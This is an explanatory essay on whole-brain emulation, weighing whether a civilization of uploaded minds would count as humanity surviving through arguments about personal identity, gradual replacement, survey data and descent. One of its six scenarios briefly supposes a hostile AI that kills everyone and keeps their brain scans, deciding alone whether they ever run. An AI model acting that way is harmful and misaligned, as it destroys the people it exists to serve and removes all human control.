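# Would a civilization of uploaded minds count as humanity surviving?

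## What is an uploaded civilization, and what could it mean for humanity to survive in one?

A whole-brain emulation, often called an upload, is a running computer model of a particular person's brain, meant to reproduce that person's mind. An uploaded civilization would be a society made up mainly or wholly of emulations, which might live in virtual surroundings or act in the physical world through machines. Nobody has emulated a human brain, but the idea interests economists and philosophers, partly because an emulation would be software, and whoever controlled the hardware could copy it, speed it up, pause it or alter it. Whether a world of emulations would still contain humanity, or only something that had replaced it, depends partly on facts about brains and computers and partly on what "humanity" means.

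### Emulation and simulation

The usual starting point is *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The basic idea is to scan the structure of a particular brain in detail and build a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. The term "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator reproduces the workings of an old machine closely enough to run that machine's programs.

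A simulation only has to match a system's outward behavior, while an emulation must also go through the same internal steps. Sandberg and Bostrom define the difference formally. The brain's state at time t, x(t), changes by a rule, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and produces an output, O(t) = g(x(t)). The computer model has states X(t), a rule F and an output function G. The model simulates the brain if the same inputs give the same outputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f when each state of the model is paired with a state of the brain.

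Taken strictly, this standard is too demanding. Brains probably contain chaotic dynamics, so tiny initial differences between a brain and its model would grow until the two behaved differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulation of you would then do something you might well have done tomorrow, though not exactly what you would have done.

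*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could pick up the diarist's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, it would most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it was missing. A diary holds far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain, so a chatbot that talks like a dead relative is not an emulation, however good the likeness.

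"Upload" implies more than "emulation". *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, an essay about a disputed claim from 2026, compares uploading an animal to uploading a photo: the file on the computer is the photo, so someone who claims to have uploaded an animal is claiming that the animal itself now exists in the machine. Philosophers dispute whether this could be true of a person, so it is safest to read "upload" only as a shorter name for an emulation.

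### Scan, translate, run

Producing an emulation would take three steps.

The first is the scan, which destroys the brain with present methods. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, remove it, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each section with an electron microscope. Magnetic resonance imaging of a living brain can't capture enough detail. The brain's thinnest fibres are about 50 nanometres across or less, while Sandberg and Bostrom put the limit for imaging living tissue this way at roughly 8 micrometres, more than a hundred times too coarse. They also consider replacing a living brain piece by piece with artificial parts, which might ease some worries about identity. But they think this would be technically very complex, and any technology capable of it could also scan a brain by taking it apart. The first emulated people, if there ever are any,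 will probably have lost their original brains in the process.

In the next step, translation, software aligns the images, traces each neuron, locates the synapses (the junctions where neurons signal to one another) and estimates the numbers a working model needs, such as the strength of each connection. Many of these numbers can't be determined from images alone, so Zanichelli and colleagues also want recordings of living brain activity, both to set the numbers and to check the finished model against a real brain.

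Engineers might be able to reproduce a mind without understanding it, if they had a complete inventory of its parts and the local rules by which those parts affect one another. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that someone could have all of this and still not know how the parts give rise to consciousness. A team could therefore run an emulation that talked and worked exactly like its original without knowing whether it felt anything.

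The last step is to run the model, which takes a great deal of memory and processing power. The emulated brain also needs a body to give it sensory input and something to control. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) includes "adequate virtual or real embodiment" in its description of the technology. The body could be a robot or a simulated body in a virtual world.

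Once one emulation runs, running a second requires only more hardware. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a blog essay on the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, explains that if emulations can also run faster than biological brains, a single scanned person could become a vast population of very fast thinkers. Uploading therefore bears on the fate of a civilization as well as the fate of the person being uploaded.

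### Where the idea came from, and where it stands

Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea back to the scientist J. D. Bernal, who in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) imagined people replacing their brain cells with synthetic parts without breaking the continuity of consciousness. Bernal then pictured minds spread through space and communicating by radiation, and still called the result "humanity". In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956), a central computer stores the citizens' minds and loads them into new bodies. Ralph Merkle's 1989 report on mapping the brain's wiring was the first careful technical analysis. Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* brought the idea to a wider public at about the same time, and Hanson first examined the economics of copyable minds in 1994.

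Mind uploading remains hypothetical. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show synapses measures about one cubic millimetre. Researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons in 2024, the number in a human brain, but Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* explains that they had to guess the wiring from a coarse MRI scan of one researcher's head. In *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the McGovern Institute's interviews with brain researchers at MIT, doctoral student Davy Deng notes that scientists still cannot emulate the brain activity of even a one-millimetre worm, although they have its complete wiring diagram.

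Sandberg and Bostrom describe several levels of success in emulating a human brain. A "species generic" emulation would show the full range of typical human behaviour and learning without being anyone in particular. An "individual" emulation would resemble one specific brain more than any other and would keep most of that person's memories and skills. The three higher levels are filling the person's social role, having the same kind of conscious experiences, and being a continuation of the original person. In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom largely set these three aside as poorly understood and hard to test. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise leave out consciousness and the preservation of personality. These omissions are reasonable in engineering documents, but they mean that even a perfect technical success would leave the question of humanity's survival almost entirely unanswered.

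### Four meanings of "humanity survives"

People who disagree about uploaded futures are often answering different questions. At least four are in play.

The narrowest kind of survival is that of the people now alive. Practically everyone who was alive in 1850 is dead, and nobody thinks humanity has ended since. Emulation makes this kind of survival relevant because the present generation might not have to die, provided that a scanned person really wakes up in the computer rather than dying and leaving a copy behind. Whether a person survives also depends on what a person is. Caitlin Lienkaemper, another of the researchers in the McGovern Institute interviews, says that she is her body as much as her thoughts, and that existing only as thoughts on a computer would not be living in any meaningful sense.

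"Humanity" can also mean the species *Homo sapiens*, which survives as long as there are biological humans, meaning living members of the species with organic bodies and brains. This meaning is the easiest to apply because it only requires counting organisms. An emulation has no cells, so it isn't counted, however human its thoughts may be.

The human lineage is a wider notion. It includes present humans and everything that counts as descended from them, but what counts as descent is unclear. Descent normally runs through birth. One could extend it to minds that people copied from their own brains, or even to minds that people merely designed. Catherine Liang, also interviewed by the McGovern Institute, uses the phrase "digital descendant" for a model that imitates someone's memories, personality and behaviour, which is much less than an emulation. If imitation is enough for descent, the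 lineage will be very hard to end, but if descent requires biological reproduction, the lineage ends with the species.

Finally, one can ask whether what is valuable about humanity continues. The answer depends on what one values, and people value different things, such as happiness, love, knowledge, art, and perhaps the freedom to choose how to live. The Scientific American essay ranks consciousness highest. If emulations felt nothing, a world that had replaced biological humans with them would have lost what made human life worth living, even if its economy boomed. The essay also says that Hanson's book treats emulations as a worthy replacement for biological humans. To call them that is to accept that the species is lost while claiming that its value continues, so someone who replies that a replacement is not survival may not disagree.

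The answers can differ widely. Suppose, for example, that a disease makes everyone on Earth sterile and nobody finds a cure. Of eight billion people, one million choose destructive scanning near the end of their lives, and the rest die without being scanned. A century and a half later, there are no organic humans, but there are a million emulations who speak today's languages, argue about today's books and remember their parents.

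The species is extinct. Nearly everyone from the last generation is dead, and the other million are alive only if people survive scanning. The lineage continues if emulations count as descendants, and perhaps much of what was valuable remains. Now suppose that the emulations are not conscious. The species is still extinct, and someone who traces descent through copied brain structure has no new reason to say that the lineage has ended. But anyone who thinks value requires experience would say that nothing valuable remains. Suppose instead that the emulations are conscious and that one remote village escaped the disease. *Homo sapiens* then survives, but nothing has changed for the million emulations.

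### Six uploaded futures

The sterile world mixes several issues together. The six cases below pull them apart.

1. Everyone chooses destructive scanning. Computers run one emulation of each person, with no edits, and the biological bodies die.
2. Copies of a few hundred scanned people run the economy. Biological humans live on at the margin.
3. Copies of a few hundred scanned people run the economy, as in case 2, but biological humans have died out.
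4. Biological humans have died out, as in case 3, and over many generations the emulations have undergone editing to make them better workers.
5. The successors are artificial minds that engineers built from the pooled brain data of many people. No successor matches any one person.
6. A hostile AI kills everyone and keeps scans of their brains. It stores the scans and, in some versions, sometimes runs them.

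Biological humans are alive only in case 2, so if "humanity" means the species, it survives only in that case. Under the other three meanings, the question is still mostly unanswered.

Case 1 removes coercion, editing and the selection of a favoured few, so that we can ask whether emulations carry on the lives of the people they came from and, if they do not, whether humanity can still survive. It is not a forecast, since it is hard to imagine eight billion people all agreeing.

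Cases 2 and 3 come from economics. In Hanson's scenario, as the Scientific American essay summarizes it, some biological humans live at the edges of the new society on income from their investments in it. The essay considers this too optimistic because such clever emulations should find a way to take the income, and biological humans would then go extinct unless the emulations chose to support them. On that view, case 2 would lead to case 3. The population of emulations could be identical in both cases, so comparing them isolates what the continued presence of biological humans adds. In both cases, billions of emulations could be copied from only a few hundred scanned people, with all the copies of one person forming a "copy clan".

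Case 4 differs from case 3 only in the editing. Each change might be small, and each generation might recognize the one before it, but the last generation might barely resemble the people who were first scanned.

In case 5 there is no original for a successor to resemble. A successor could pass Sandberg and Bostrom's "species generic" test by behaving and learning as humans typically do, but fail their "individual" test. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, a reply to a company's announcement in March 2026, makes the same distinction for insects. It classes a system without the specific memories or synaptic weights of an individual as a generic model, not an upload. By that standard the successors in case 5 are brain-derived AI, meaning systems that are built with data from brains but do not reproduce any one person's mind. The standard does not settle whether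 they might still belong to the human lineage.

In case 6, the scans could be as complete as in case 1, but nobody agreed to them, and the AI alone decides whether any of these minds ever runs again, for how long and for what purpose. If the AI only stores the scans, there are no running minds, only the information from which someone could restart them.

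## Does a person survive destructive brain scanning, or is only a copy left?

In case 1, everyone on Earth goes through a destructive scan. Everyone has died unless the emulations are the people who were scanned, rather than copies of them. The dispute is over numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing, as opposed to being exactly alike. Two new coins may be indistinguishable, but they are not numerically identical because there are two of them.

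Whether an emulation would be conscious is a separate question from whether it would be the original person. Even if it thought, felt and remembered just as the original did, that wouldn't be enough to make it the same person. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, an excerpt from a longer 2010 paper, imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same conscious states. If someone kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers is dead. So the right mental organization may be enough for consciousness, but not for being a particular person.

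### The copy objection

The objection is easiest to see when a scanner records everything in the brain without harming the subject. Chalmers calls the subject Dave, the biological man after the scan BioDave, and the emulation DigiDave. BioDave will assume that Dave's house and friends are still his, and that DigiDave is some sort of copy. If a technician then pointed a gun at BioDave, it would be odd to tell him that he had nothing to fear because DigiDave was still running.

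In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. When the scan leaves the original alive, the emulation is not the person who sat down in the chair. That person is still in the chair.
2. If the emulation is not that person while the original lives, destroying the original's body cannot turn it into that person.
3. A destructive scan yields the same emulation and only destroys the body sooner.
4. So after a destructive scan, the emulation is not the person who sat down, and that person is dead.

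Chalmers gives a shorter version, with steps 2 and 3 rolled into one, and calls it the argument from nondestructive uploading.

Derek Parfit raised the problem without computers in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A traveller on Earth steps into a "teletransporter", which scans his body, destroys it and sends the information to Mars, where another machine builds an exact replica out of new matter. The replica remembers pressing the button and feels that he has travelled. In a variation called the branch-line case, a newer scanner leaves the body intact, so the traveller can talk to his replica on Mars. The traveller will soon have a heart attack, but the replica will feel nothing when it happens and will live for another forty years. *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many* (Weaver and Turri, 2018) quotes a passage in which the traveller finds it clear that the replica "is not me".

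BioDave and DigiDave are certainly two people, since they are in different places and soon have different thoughts. But the objection also has to show that DigiDave is not *Dave*, the man who existed before the scan. That follows only if Dave is BioDave and no one else. The natural reason to think so is that BioDave has Dave's body, but anyone who expects to survive uploading already denies that having the same body is what counts. The same ambiguity arises when the traveller on the branch line says "me". He can mean the man now waiting for a heart attack, who is plainly not on Mars, or the man who walked into the scanner, whose fate is in dispute.

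So the thought experiment can't settle the matter without a theory of what makes someone at one time the same person as someone at another.

### Psychological continuity

The standard argument that you would survive an upload is psychological. The philosopher Eric Olson, who disputes its conclusion, explains that the emulation's mental properties would resemble yours and be caused by them, much as the ones you had yesterday caused the ones you have today. Many people assume that this is enough for a person to continue existing, in which case the person in the computer would be you.

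Psychological connectedness, which comes in degrees, consists of direct links between a person at one time and a person at another, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an intention, or keeping a belief or character trait. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. An example from the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid shows why both terms are necessary. An old general remembers what he did as a young officer, and the officer remembered what he did as a boy, but the general remembers nothing of his boyhood. As far as memory goes, the general is not connected to the boy, but he is continuous with him through the officer. Continuity is therefore the better candidate for what makes them one person.

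By this measure, a perfect scan makes little difference. The emulation would have about as many direct links to Dave as Dave himself would have had the next morning, and far more than he would have had twenty years later.

The view that psychological continuity is enough for identity runs into trouble when one person has two continuers. If x is y, then y is x, and if x is y and y is z, then x is z. De Freitas and Rips (2024) set out these logical rules of identity in *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?* before testing whether people follow them. BioDave, the biological original, and DigiDave, the upload, are both psychologically continuous with Dave. If continuity were enough for identity, both would be Dave, so BioDave would be DigiDave, which he obviously isn't.

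One repair is to add a no-branching clause, so that a later person is Dave if he is psychologically continuous with Dave *and nobody else is*. Dave then survives a destructive scan that leads to a single emulation. But a harmless scan leaves two people who are continuous with Dave, so he does not survive it. Even the man who gets up from the chair is somebody new, which is hard to believe. The clause also means that a technician could end an uploaded person's life by starting a second emulation in another city, without touching the first.

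Closest-continuer theories avoid the worst of this. On these views, a person survives as the later being most closely related to him, within certain limits. After a nondestructive scan, Dave is BioDave, who has his body as well as his psychology. After a destructive scan, DigiDave is the closest remaining continuer, so Dave is DigiDave. The emulation is therefore a mere copy while the original lives, but step 2 of the objection is false on these views because destroying the original changes who the emulation is.

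Chalmers notes that some will find the closest-continuer view unacceptable because it makes a person's survival depend on facts outside that person. He describes a possible future in which people make a series of uploads from Dave's frozen brain and later reactivate the brain itself. On this view, the latest upload might be Dave for years and then stop being Dave when somebody revives the brain, even though nothing in the upload has changed. The view fits many people's intuitions about who survives, but it seems to have been tailored to them, and it offers little explanation of why the existence of a closer continuer should matter so much.

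### Bodies and brains

Olson is best known for defending animalism, the view that each of us is a human animal and exists for as long as that animal does. His main argument starts with the animal sitting where you are sitting. It has a working brain, so presumably it is thinking. If you aren't that animal, then two thinkers are having your thoughts, and it's unclear how you could know which of them you are, so it seems better to say that you are the animal.

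If that is right, a destructive scan kills the person however good the emulation is, because it kills the animal and the computer contains no animal. The copy objection then hardly depends on its thought experiment.

The hardest case for animalism is the brain transplant. If surgeons moved your brain into another body, most people would say that you went with it, but a strict animalist has to say that you stayed behind with an empty skull, or died. Some philosophers therefore hold that a person goes where the brain goes. This view fits the common judgment about transplants, but it differs from animalism only about operations that keep the brain alive. Both views imply that a person does not survive a destructive scan, which cuts the brain into slices.

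Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider raise an objection to uploading that concerns location and doesn't tie a person to any particular tissue. They argue that concrete things move by passing through the places in between. If Dave is in his skull at one moment and in a computer at the next, he has made a jump that no person has made before, with no continuous path from the brain to the machine. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, quote this argument and reply that minds have no location. They say a brain instantiates a mind much as a page instantiates a sentence, so uploading doesn't require the mind to move.

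One could also object that the scan data follow a continuous path through cables and storage, and that every feature of the emulation has its cause somewhere along that path. Corabi and Schneider could accept this and still deny that a person travels along the cable. A fax of a letter also has a continuous causal history, but the original paper stays on the sender's desk. Their argument is therefore strong if a person is a concrete thing, like the paper, but has little force if a person is more like the message written on it.

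### Identity may not be what matters

Parfit concludes that philosophers have been wrong to worry about identity. He considers a person whose two brain hemispheres are put into two different bodies, each of which wakes up with the person's memories and character. If only one half had survived the operation, most people who think a person can survive a brain transplant would say that the patient had survived. It is strange to say that he dies because the other half survived too. Yet he can't be identical with both of the resulting people, since they are not identical with each other.

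Parfit concludes that what we rationally care about in survival is psychological continuity and connectedness, which he calls relation R, rather than identity. Relation R can hold between one earlier person and two later ones, so on this view Dave has what matters in survival after a harmless scan as well as a destructive one. Whether DigiDave is "really" Dave may then be an empty question, meaning that someone who already knew every fact about the case would learn nothing more from the answer. Chalmers thinks the best reply open to an optimist about uploading is along these lines, treating copying as a case of fission.

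Parfit's view is less comforting to BioDave than to Dave. Before the scan, Dave can look forward to DigiDave's life as a continuation of his own. An hour after the scan, BioDave has an hour of experience that DigiDave lacks, and it will be lost when BioDave dies. Losing an hour might be no worse than the amnesia that sometimes follows a blow to the head, but if BioDave lives for another ten years, far more is lost. A scan that destroys the brain leaves no period of separate life to lose, so it is easier for Parfit's view to handle than the harmless scan in the copy objection.

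If BioDave and DigiDave both have what matters, it also isn't obvious which of them owns the house or is married to Dave's wife. Chalmers finds these practical questions uncomfortable for the view, though a court could presumably decide who owns the house.

Wiley and Koene go further than Parfit and, following Michael Cerullo, recommend a theory of branching identity, in which one mind can split into several descendants with equal claims to the original identity. The theory still treats identity as what matters, but lets it branch. To avoid the logical problem, it needs a looser relation than "x is y", which the distinction between types and tokens provides. A novel is a type and its printed copies are tokens, so printing ten thousand copies does not create ten thousand novels. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature*, a philosophical paper on personal identity and legal and moral responsibility,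 uses the same distinction to permit branching.

A person can survive uploading if people are types, meaning abstract objects that can have many instances, as a book can have many copies. In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater (2021) argues that uploading works *only* if the mind is an abstract object of this kind. The leading theories of personal identity take the mind to be a concrete particular, so he concludes that they are incompatible with uploading, and that Chalmers's defence of uploading is unsound for the same reason.

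Goldwater may be asking too much of the psychological theorist, who can say that a person is a concrete process that continues in new hardware. But he is right that the comparison with books is flawed. Burning one of two copies of a novel destroys no part of the story, but when BioDave dies a year after the scan, a year of memories and plans is lost. The existence of another token of his type will probably not console him. If a person is a pattern, it's also unclear why the pattern has to be running, so the stored scans in case 6 might count as survivors even though they never have another thought.

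### Replacing the brain one piece at a time

The strongest positive argument for survival starts from a different procedure. A tiny device attaches itself to one neuron, learns to reproduce its behaviour and takes its place. It repeats this neuron by neuron until the whole brain is artificial. Chalmers supposes that 1% of Dave's brain is replaced this way each month. Each new part behaves exactly like the one it replaces, so Dave notices nothing. Dave(n) denotes the man after n months.

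1. For every n below 100, Dave(n+1) is the same person as Dave(n).
2. If each monthly step preserves identity, then Dave(100) is Dave.
3. So Dave(100), who has no biological neurons left, is Dave.

The second premise is just the rule that if a is b and b is c, then a is c. Rejecting the first means claiming that replacing 1% of a brain with equivalent parts can kill the patient. In that case, the surgeon can replace less at a time, down to a single neuron. People lose neurons all the time, and nobody thinks losing one might be fatal.

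Arguments of this form are often distrusted because removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. An opponent can say that Dave's survival fades in the same way, so that Dave(50) is partly Dave and Dave(100) is hardly Dave at all. Chalmers replies that it's unclear why anyone should think this. The matter in our brains is also gradually replaced during ordinary life, and we don't normally conclude that this is slowly killing us.

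He adds a second argument, which assumes that Dave stays awake. Replacing a few neurons doesn't interrupt Dave's consciousness from one moment to the next. If nothing interrupts it between moments, he has a single stream of consciousness from beginning to end, which belongs to a single person. This is more persuasive than counting neurons because a continuous stream of consciousness would connect the stages of the procedure.

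Chalmers then speeds things up. If Dave survives a replacement that takes years, it's hard to see why he wouldn't survive one that takes hours, or minutes, or seconds. At the limit, the whole brain goes at once. This yields the argument for optimism:

1. Dave survives gradual uploading.
2. If Dave survives gradual uploading, he survives instant uploading.
3. So Dave survives instant uploading.

The conclusion contradicts that of the copy objection, so at least one of the two arguments has a false premise. Chalmers thinks the pessimist should attack the second premise here, by holding that the intermediate stages help carry identity from one system to the next. Similarly, people commonly judge that the ship of Theseus remains the same ship when its owner replaces the planks one at a time, but that a duplicate built from scratch is a new ship. Chalmers leans towards optimism about destructive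 uploading but is unsure enough that he would hesitate before undergoing it, though he would be happy to undergo gradual uploading.

### Does going slowly help?

Wiley and Koene think it is a mistake to believe that gradual replacement preserves a person while scan-and-copy kills him, even if both work perfectly. To make the comparison fair, they stipulate that both procedures end with the same object, a physical network of artificial neurons that matches down to the last atom. They then connect the two through an intermediate procedure, instantaneous replacement, in which devices sit beside all the neurons and take over together when someone flips a switch.

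One argument rests on comparing scan-and-copy with the instantaneous replacement of neurons by artificial ones. The obvious difference is distance, since the copy might be across the room. But an artificial neuron can't occupy the same space as the neuron it replaces. Its centre is perhaps 10 to 100 microns away, and the neuron's function jumps across that gap without passing through the middle. Corabi and Schneider's objection to discontinuous motion therefore applies inside the skull as well. Anyone who thinks the larger distance is fatal has to name the distance at which identity fails, or explain how an identical brain could be 70% the original person at one distance and 30% at another.

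Wiley and Koene then compare instantaneous with gradual replacement, which differ in speed. Even gradual replacement would be fast. Finishing in 100 days means replacing about 10,000 neurons every second, and finishing in a day means replacing about a million every second. Anyone who thinks only gradual replacement preserves the person must again identify a speed at which the patient dies, or a range of speeds over which he gradually turns into someone else, although every speed ends with the same brain. Since there is no evidence of any such effect, Wiley and Koene appeal to simplicity and conclude that speed and distance are irrelevant, so either both procedures preserve the person or neither does.

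This is a good argument against preferring gradual replacement only because it is slow or happens inside the head. (It would have been better without the claim that the tiny jumps add up to hundreds or thousands of kilometres, since adding up the distances for separate neurons doesn't show that anything moved far.) The argument is weaker against Chalmers's suggestion about intermediate stages. In gradual replacement, each new part joins a working brain, exchanges signals with the remaining biological neurons, and helps to produce Dave's next thought before the next neuron is replaced. In scan-and-copy, no artificial neuron ever works alongside a biological one. This difference isn't just one of distance or time, and there is some reason to think it matters, because a living body also renews itself by taking new material into a process that is already going on.

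Wiley and Koene could answer that the period of joint working shrinks as the replacement gets faster, and ask exactly when it becomes too short. There may be no exact answer, just as there is no exact number of grains that makes a heap. They anticipate this comparison and point out that everybody agrees a large mound differs from a single grain, whereas people dispute whether gradual replacement differs from scan-and-copy. They are right, so the continuum between the two procedures is not evidence for a difference, but it is not evidence against one either.

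The remaining claim is that if two procedures produce identical results, a person survives both or neither. But identity can also depend on history. An atom-perfect replica of a famous painting is not the canvas the artist touched, even if no laboratory could tell them apart, and someone who had watched the replica leave the workshop would know which it was. Wiley and Koene object that a link between identity and procedure would be undetectable and probably unfalsifiable. Yet Chalmers's twin example shows that exact likeness doesn't make two people one, so anyone who believes in numerical identity must allow it to depend on something besides the finished product.

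Wiley and Koene's stipulation about the product also limits how far their argument applies to case 1. They compare one artificial brain with another, while the emulations in case 1 are programs that may share their hardware with many others. Wiley and Koene believe a simulation should do just as well, but this is an additional premise, and a person could reasonably reject it while accepting that people survive gradual replacement inside the skull.

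Even if a person survives either both procedures or neither, a pessimist can conclude that gradual replacement also kills, just less noticeably. Wiley and Koene recognize that their main argument leaves this possibility open. They also argue for survival on other grounds, partly that bodies and buildings outlast their materials, and partly the comparison with books, which raises the problem of BioDave's lost year again.

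### What philosophers and other people believe

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the results of the 2020 PhilPapers Survey. Of the 7,685 academic philosophers invited, mostly from English-speaking countries, 1,785 completed it. The survey included questions on mind uploading, described as replacing the brain with a digital emulation, and on a teletransporter that uses new matter.

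| | Survival | Death | Other | Answers (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind uploading | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% | 1,000 |
| Teletransporter | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% | 1,600 |

The percentages include people who only lean towards an answer. Everyone received the teletransporter question, but only a random sixth of respondents and those who volunteered for extra questions received the uploading question, so the two groups differ somewhat.

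Only 27.5% expect to survive uploading, although 43.7% favour a psychological view of personal identity, against 19.1% for a biological view and 14.9% for the view that identity is some further fact. These figures are compatible because a philosopher may think that psychological continuity is enough for survival and still doubt that a computer could have a psychology in the relevant sense. In the same survey, only 39.2% accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, so the 54.2% who answered "death" are not all endorsing the copy objection. The teletransporter is a clearer test of that objection because it produces a living body, and philosophers are almost evenly split on whether a person would survive it. Chalmers reports that in the 2009 survey, 67% of those who held a psychological view called teletransportation survival, compared with 12% of those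 who held a biological view.

Philosophers who use the teletransporter thought experiment often claim to describe how everyone thinks about persons, and surveys can test that claim. Weaver and Turri told 100 American adults about a man called Derek who steps into a machine on Earth. In one version, a figure steps out on Venus and hugs Derek's wife while another steps out on Mars and hugs his mother. Seventy per cent said Derek hugged both. When asked to tick every place where Derek was, 56% ticked both planets. The pattern held in stories where surgeons put half of Derek's brain into each of two new bodies (73%) and where the two figures spent up to a week apart (80%). Weaver and Turri conclude that ordinary people don't accept the rule that a person can be in only one place at a time.

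In these stories, though, nobody is left on Earth. Neither arrival has a better claim than the other, so the experiments don't test the copy objection, which depends on the original still being there. De Freitas and Rips tested that situation by asking people to imagine that scientists had made a perfect copy of them. When the original stayed alive and the story described the copy only from the outside, 87% said they were the original and the other 13% said "both".

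In one version, the scientists kill the original just before the copy wakes. When the copy was described only from the outside, 11% of participants said that they were now the copy and 13% said that they were both the original and the copy, so about a quarter thought that they lived on in the copy. Other participants read a few extra lines about what it is like to wake up as the copy and feel that one has somehow switched bodies. Of these, 29% chose the copy and 32% chose both, for a total of about 60%, even though the extra lines added almost no information. Every participant already knew that the copy was perfect, and a perfect copy would feel like the original.

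De Freitas and Rips also doubt that people who answer "both" mean it literally. When they asked participants to imagine arriving in two houses at once, only 26% reported picturing two consciousnesses. Most pictured one that switched between the houses or watched them side by side. Still, the answer isn't just a slip. In De Freitas and Rips's own version of the Derek story, 62% said "both", and 57% did so even when asked which of the two men could get into bed with Derek's wife.

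None of this could show who survives. But the copy objection gets much of its force from how obvious its first steps seem, and that depends a good deal on whether the story is told from the viewpoint of someone watching the scan or from that of the upload.

### The verdicts on case 1

Case 1 is about as favourable to survival as destructive scanning can be, since each unedited emulation has no rival. If psychological continuity is enough for identity, all eight billion people wake up in the computers. They also survive if the theory includes a no-branching clause, but each of them will cease to exist if anyone ever runs a second copy alongside the first. Closest-continuer theories also imply that everyone survives, at least until an equally close rival appears. On the branching view of identity, everyone survives and extra copies are no threat, because they would only be extra continuations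 of the same person.

If animalism or a brain view is correct, everyone who is scanned dies, and the emulations are new people who seem to remember someone else's childhood. Corabi and Schneider's objection leads to the same result, because it holds that no one can jump from a skull to a computer. On Goldwater's argument, people survive if minds are abstract and die if minds are concrete.

On Parfit's view, eight billion people might have ceased to exist, yet the outcome might be about as good as ordinary survival. There would be nothing to mourn, since each emulation would carry on the plans, friendships and memories of the person before it. A relative who insisted that her brother was dead wouldn't be factually wrong, but according to Parfit she would be giving personal identity more importance than it deserves.

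The survey percentages cannot be used to estimate how many people would survive. Uploading works the same way for everybody in case 1, so if the pessimists are right, none of the eight billion people would survive. (Whether humanity could outlive all of its members is a further question.) Watching earlier volunteers would not show later ones whether they would survive. The first emulations would remember entering the scanner, recognize their families and report that the procedure had worked, even if the people they remember being had died during it.

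## If the scanned people die, can humanity survive without them?

Suppose the pessimists are right and a destructive scan kills the person scanned. In case 1, eight billion people have died, and eight billion emulations who remember their lives have replaced them. This would be terrible for the people who died, but it might not be the end of humanity. Humanity already survives the replacement of all its members about once a century.

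### The people of 1850

The argument from ordinary generations is short:

1. Everyone who was alive in 1850 has died.
2. Humanity did not end as a result.
3. So humanity can survive the deaths of all the people who make it up at a particular time.
4. So the deaths of all the scanned people in case 1 do not by themselves show that humanity has ended.

In *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) observes that everyone now alive will be dead before long, yet world leaders don't treat this as a crisis. He compares this with P. D. James's novel *Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile and no woman has given birth for more than twenty-five years. People in the novel can expect ordinary life spans, as we do, but unlike us, they expect no one to live after them. They regard their situation as a catastrophe, and Scheffler thinks we would too.

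Most extinction research has not needed to distinguish killing everyone from leaving nobody behind. A review by ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), *Extinction of the human species*, centers on the question "what could kill everyone, and how likely is it to happen?" This works well for asteroids and engineered pandemics, which would leave no successors if they killed everyone. But if destructive scanning kills the person scanned, scanning everyone would kill all of humanity and still leave eight billion uploaded minds.

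The argument doesn't show that emulations are successors of the right kind. The people of 1850 had children and raised them, so the generations overlapped. If everyone in case 1 were scanned on the same day, there would be no overlap. An example in *On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2017) suggests why this might matter. Frick imagines successive generations that don't know earlier ones existed, so each has to start from scratch. The species survives, but he thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost. Emulations would not have this problem, since they would remember far more of the world before the scan than any child learns from its parents.

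Whether the people survive and whether the lineage continues are therefore separate questions.

| | The lineage continues | The lineage ends |
|---|---|---|
| **The people survive** | Medicine stops ageing, and people go on having children | Everyone wakes up as an emulation, but only organisms belong to the lineage |
| **The people die** | Everyone alive in 1850 died, and their descendants are alive today | An asteroid kills everyone |

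Case 1 could go in any of the four cells, depending on what a person is and what counts as descent. The top right cell is the strangest because it has people outliving humanity, much as the citizens of East Germany outlived East Germany. If a person remains part of humanity for as long as she exists, this cell is empty.

### Four tests of descent

If the scanned people are dead, the emulations need some other connection to humanity than being its old members.

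The simplest test for belonging to the lineage is whether a successor inherited its genes from human parents. Emulations have no genes, so the successors in cases 1, 3 and 5 all fail. The test also gives doubtful results for biological successors. If a laboratory assembled a human genome from chemicals and a couple raised the resulting child, she would fail the test, but hardly anyone would say that she wasn't human. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, imagines a virus that destroys everybody's ability to reason. People go on having children, so their descendants pass the test, but Finneron-Burns thinks humanity has ended because there is no more science, art or complex language.

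Causal descent from particular human minds is a more generous test. Each emulation in case 1 has its memories and character because one particular person had them. The same is true in case 3, although all the emulations descend from a few hundred people. Copying an emulation would require outside machinery, but this needn't disqualify it. Wilson, in *A (Not-so-radical) Solution to the Species Problem*, defines a lineage as a sequence of reproducing entities, and viruses have lineages even though infected cells copy them. Case 5 is harder because the successors owe their design to many human brains but do not continue any one mind. A child also combines features of two people without being either of them, so mixing alone can't be the objection.

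Causal descent from a human mind is too broad a test of survival, because diaries and cake recipes also come from human minds. The test must also specify how much of the mind has to be preserved.

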